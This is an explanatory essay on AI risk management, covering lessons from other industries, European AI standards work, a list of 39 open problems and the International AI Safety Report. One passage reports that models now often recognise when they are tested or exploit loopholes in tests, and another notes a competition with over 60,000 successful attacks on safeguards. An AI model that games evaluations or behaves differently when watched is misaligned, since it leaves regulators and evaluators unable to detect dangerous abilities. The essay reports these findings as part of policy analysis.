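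Britain's nuclear regulator relies less on numbers. An operator submits a safety case arguing that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable, and the regulator judges each plant separately. Both countries have a public body that can refuse a licence. In 2024, by contrast, AI companies defined acceptable risk themselves, and governments tested models only with the companies' permission. The European Commission can now test models without that permission.

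When companies write the rules, the rules also differ between companies. Suppose a model could help a science student make a dangerous pathogen. Under the policies of the time, Anthropic would have stopped developing the model until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI would not have released it but could have kept developing it, and someone could have stolen it in the meantime.

Behrens and Özcan note that other industries often got their rules only after a disaster. The United States adopted safety procedures for federally owned dams in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam failed. Even a strict regime can fail if the regulator lacks information. Two Boeing aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing more than 300 people, and investigators found that the company had not told regulators or pilots critical facts about an automated flight-control feature. Aviation's one-in-a-billion figure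 did not prevent this. An AI regulator would depend on developers' candour at least as much.

The guest commentary *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that nuclear power is a poor model for AI because nuclear technology changes slowly, while new AI models appear every few months. It recommends borrowing from finance for fast-moving risks, from cybersecurity for risks that involve an adversary, and from environmental protection for harm to outsiders. Financial firms, for example, make one person responsible for each type of risk, and these people meet regularly as a committee.

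Behrens and Özcan draw a less favorable lesson from finance. Before the 2008 crisis, American regulators trusted financial institutions to manage their own risks, and the institutions took on far too much risk. The two accounts are compatible, because an AI company can copy a bank's committee without the government copying how regulators treated banks. But banks had risk managers before 2008 too, so the committee is unlikely to be enough without an outside check.

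### A catalogue of risks, and a campaign for enforcement

The AI Standards Lab, a group that supports the writing of AI standards, produced a catalogue called *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024). It lists what can go wrong with general-purpose AI and what a company can do about it. The closest comparison is the AI Risk Repository, which sorts risks by cause and by the area of life they affect. The Lab's main addition is the measures, which a standards committee needs because it has to specify what companies must do.

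Some of the catalogue's categories overlap, and the Lab leaves readers to choose how to organise them, so a company could not use it as a checklist to prove it had considered everything. Ziosi and colleagues cite the catalogue as a source of possible safeguards in their 2026 paper, but three of the paper's co-authors belong to the Lab, so the citation is weak evidence of the catalogue's influence elsewhere.

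The Future Society and the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) have recently focused on enforcement. Both signed the November 2026 letter urging EU leaders to make full use of the AI Act's powers. Enforcement complements the work on methods, because a developer's risk estimate is of little use to the public if no official can check it.

### How Europe writes an AI standard

CEN and CENELEC are European standards organisations whose members are national bodies, such as Germany's DIN and Finland's SFS. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes standards to support the AI Act. A company that follows these standards can be presumed to comply with the matching article of the law, so their wording matters to companies.

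A working group writes a draft, and the committee then sends it for public enquiry. According to adamleonsmith's newsletter post *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, countries have 12 weeks to vote and comment. Seventeen partner and liaison organisations, including the European Trade Union Confederation, can also comment. A second, formal vote normally follows.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the formal vote on AI standards whose enquiry has a positive outcome. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary. Under the faster procedure, the committee waits until the next version of the standard to address comments from the enquiry. If a safety researcher finds a loophole during the enquiry, companies may therefore use it for years before the committee closes it.

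The committee's risk-management standard, prEN 18228, has moved slowly. DIN's *AI Risk Management* dates the start of the project to April 2024, and the draft that went to members, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), is from May 2026. Finland took comments from 10 May to 9 July (SFS, 2026). Germany's public enquiry on a bilingual edition ran from 11 September to 11 November (DIN, 2026), so the standard was still a draft in the autumn. A companion standard on quality management is further ahead, as its approval vote closed on 11 June, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

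Under the draft, a provider identifies hazards, estimates and evaluates the risks, controls them, and monitors whether the controls work. StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management* gives the draft's scope as risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout a system's life. The drafters excluded risks to organisations themselves, such as lawsuits, and so followed Guide 51's concept of risk rather than ISO 31000's.

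The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but, like the Code of Practice, does not specify an acceptable level. It is also written for providers of AI systems, such as a company that sells a hiring tool, whereas the Code is for developers of the most capable models. Finishing the draft would therefore not by itself replace the Code for those developers.

In October 2023, Campos of SaferAI reported ten months of standards work. That work came before this project formally began, so it is not a reason to credit him with the current draft.

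### Thirty-nine open problems

Most existing standards on AI risk predate general-purpose models. In February 2026, Ziosi and colleagues published a list of 39 problems, from planning to mitigation, that a standard for frontier AI would have to resolve. They name the people best placed to work on each problem, and include developers' staff for all but two. The 29 authors include eight from Oxford, three from SaferAI, two from Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, two from MIT and one from Concordia AI.

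Ziosi and colleagues sort the problems by the kind of work they need. Some exist because scientists have not agreed on an answer, such as how to test a model's abilities so that the results stay valid and repeatable as models improve. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can change the result, and testers may give a model fewer attempts, less computing time or weaker tools than its users will. Two competent teams could test the same model for hacking skill and place it on opposite sides of a developer's threshold. A regulator could not settle this by demanding better tests, because researchers have not agreed on what would make a test better.

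Other problems arise because frontier AI conflicts with established practice. Under Guide 51, a manufacturer first designs the danger out, then adds guards, and relies on warnings last. For example, a toy without small parts is safer than one with a label about choking. The nearest equivalent to designing out the danger in AI is removing dangerous material from the training data. Early evidence suggests that this can keep a model from acquiring complex scientific knowledge, but not simpler tendencies such as toxic language. Developers therefore cannot assume, as Guide 51's order does, that the earliest intervention is the most reliable.

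The remaining problems are failures of implementation, where people broadly agree on what to do but have not done it. Almost everyone accepts that an outside assessor should be independent, but the developer often chooses and pays the assessor, decides what to examine, and may be able to block the publication of bad results. Ziosi and colleagues collect several proposed remedies, including pooled funding, a regulator's list from which assessors rotate, and a legal right to publish critical findings. OpenAI's November 2026 agreement with Apollo Research addresses part of the problem by preventing OpenAI from removing findings merely because they are unfavourable, although OpenAI still selected Apollo.

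Nearly half of the 39 problems are conflicts with established practice, about a third are failures of implementation and about a fifth are gaps in scientific agreement. SaferAI complained in 2023 that developers had ignored ordinary risk management. That complaint fits the failures of implementation well, but it fits the conflicts less well, because a developer that followed the older standards more diligently would still run into difficulty.

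Ziosi and colleagues propose no solutions to the problems they list and do not rank them by importance. They leave out security, monitoring and communication to keep the paper manageable. They warn that a stage with few listed problems may be one that researchers understand too poorly to describe.

### Where borrowing from older industries breaks down

Chemical engineers look for hazards with a method called HAZOP. They take each part of a process and ask what would happen if there were "more", "less" or "no" flow, pressure or heat. This works because they know what the process is meant to do. A general-purpose model has no comparably fixed purpose. Ziosi and colleagues accept that methods made for bounded, predictable systems come under strain when applied to frontier AI.

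Records of past accidents are less useful too. Most databases of AI incidents depend on voluntary reports, so they contain the events that attracted attention, which may not be the most likely or the most harmful. Even a complete record would not include accidents that have not happened yet.

Engineers in mature industries also know from experience how often a safeguard fails. Many AI safeguards are too new for that, and the early record is poor. Participants in one public competition carried out more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. That count omits unsuccessful attempts, so it is not a failure rate, but it shows that the safeguards were far from secure.

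Adding up risks is also difficult. Some industries let a company accept one risk if it has reduced another by at least as much. On this principle, a developer could argue that it is acceptable to release a model that adds $30 million a year in damage from cyberattacks but prevents $40 million in fraud. But there is no agreed way to weigh deaths from a biological attack against lost privacy or discrimination. Ziosi and colleagues leave open whether a single unacceptable risk should rule out the whole model. SaferAI's idea of dividing a risk budget among dangers requires an answer to that question.

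They have similar doubts about safety cases, which are less useful when the risks are numerous and poorly defined. A safety case also cannot rule out a danger that nobody has thought of. This is a notable concession from a group that wants AI developers to learn from dangerous industries, but many of those industries' practices are still worth adopting. Governments can require incident reports, for example, or pay for independent assessors, even though AI is new.

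### The International AI Safety Report

The same month, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review that governments commissioned after the Bletchley Park summit. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. One of its three chapters is about risk management.

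Bengio and colleagues find that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but that most risk-management initiatives remain voluntary. They also find that testing before release has become less reliable because models now more often recognise when they are being tested or exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* summarises their advice as layering several approaches, including modelling threats, testing capabilities and reporting incidents.

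Bengio and colleagues say that the *International AI Safety Report* makes no specific policy recommendations. They describe a dilemma in which governments may entrench ineffective measures by acting early or leave people unprotected by waiting for proof. The joint paper is more useful for drafting a standard because it breaks the uncertainty into particular questions. The report has more authority with governments, but neither document specifies an acceptable level of risk. In a foreword to the report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, calls the world's risk-management frameworks "still immature, with limited quantitative benchmarks".

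Malcolm Murray of SaferAI is one of three chapter leads in the list of contributors, which doesn't specify who led which chapter. Murray came to AI from conventional risk management. Trends Group describes him as a former head of research on enterprise risk and internal audit at the consultancy Gartner. He also co-wrote the November 2025 update to the first edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025*. That update focused on safeguards and risk management.

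### A small circle of authors

Several authors of Ziosi and colleagues' paper had roles in these other documents or in Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a report linked to a meeting of AI safety researchers that May:

| Author of the joint paper | Group | Other roles |
|---|---|---|
| Malcolm Murray | SaferAI | Chapter lead of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*; author of the 2025 update |
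| Jessica Newman | Berkeley | Writer of the 2026 report; author of the 2025 update |
| Stephen Casper | MIT, later Harvard | Writer of the 2026 report; author of the 2025 update; lead writer of the *Singapore Consensus* |
| Patricia Paskov | Oxford | Writer of the 2026 report |
| Brian Tse | Concordia AI | Member of the *Singapore Consensus* steering committee |

The overlap includes reviewers. GovAI, SaferAI and The Future Society reviewed the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* as organisations, and Campos and GovAI's director, Ben Garfinkel, reviewed it informally. Six of the nine people who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter are named in that report or the joint paper, as authors, advisers or reviewers or in the acknowledgements. If the three documents agree, a legislator should therefore not count them as three independent opinions.

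Ziosi and colleagues raise a version of this concern about the people who test models. Rigorous outside evaluation requires expertise, computing power and access, so a few well-resourced organisations do most of it, which limits how diverse the oversight can be. GovAI had acknowledged a similar weakness in its 2023 survey, for which the researchers probably favoured people they knew.

The contributors to the *International AI Safety Report* are more varied than the overlap suggests. They include Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who argue that AI is a "normal technology", and John McDermid of the University of York, a specialist in safety engineering. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft also reviewed the report. The writers heard from critics but could reject any comment, so those critics did not necessarily agree with the result.

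The joint paper's 29 authors come from a narrower range of organisations, and none lists a frontier developer, an aircraft manufacturer or a nuclear operator as an affiliation. Engineers from those companies could say which of the 18 or so conflicts with established practice are new to AI and which their own industries have already learned to manage.
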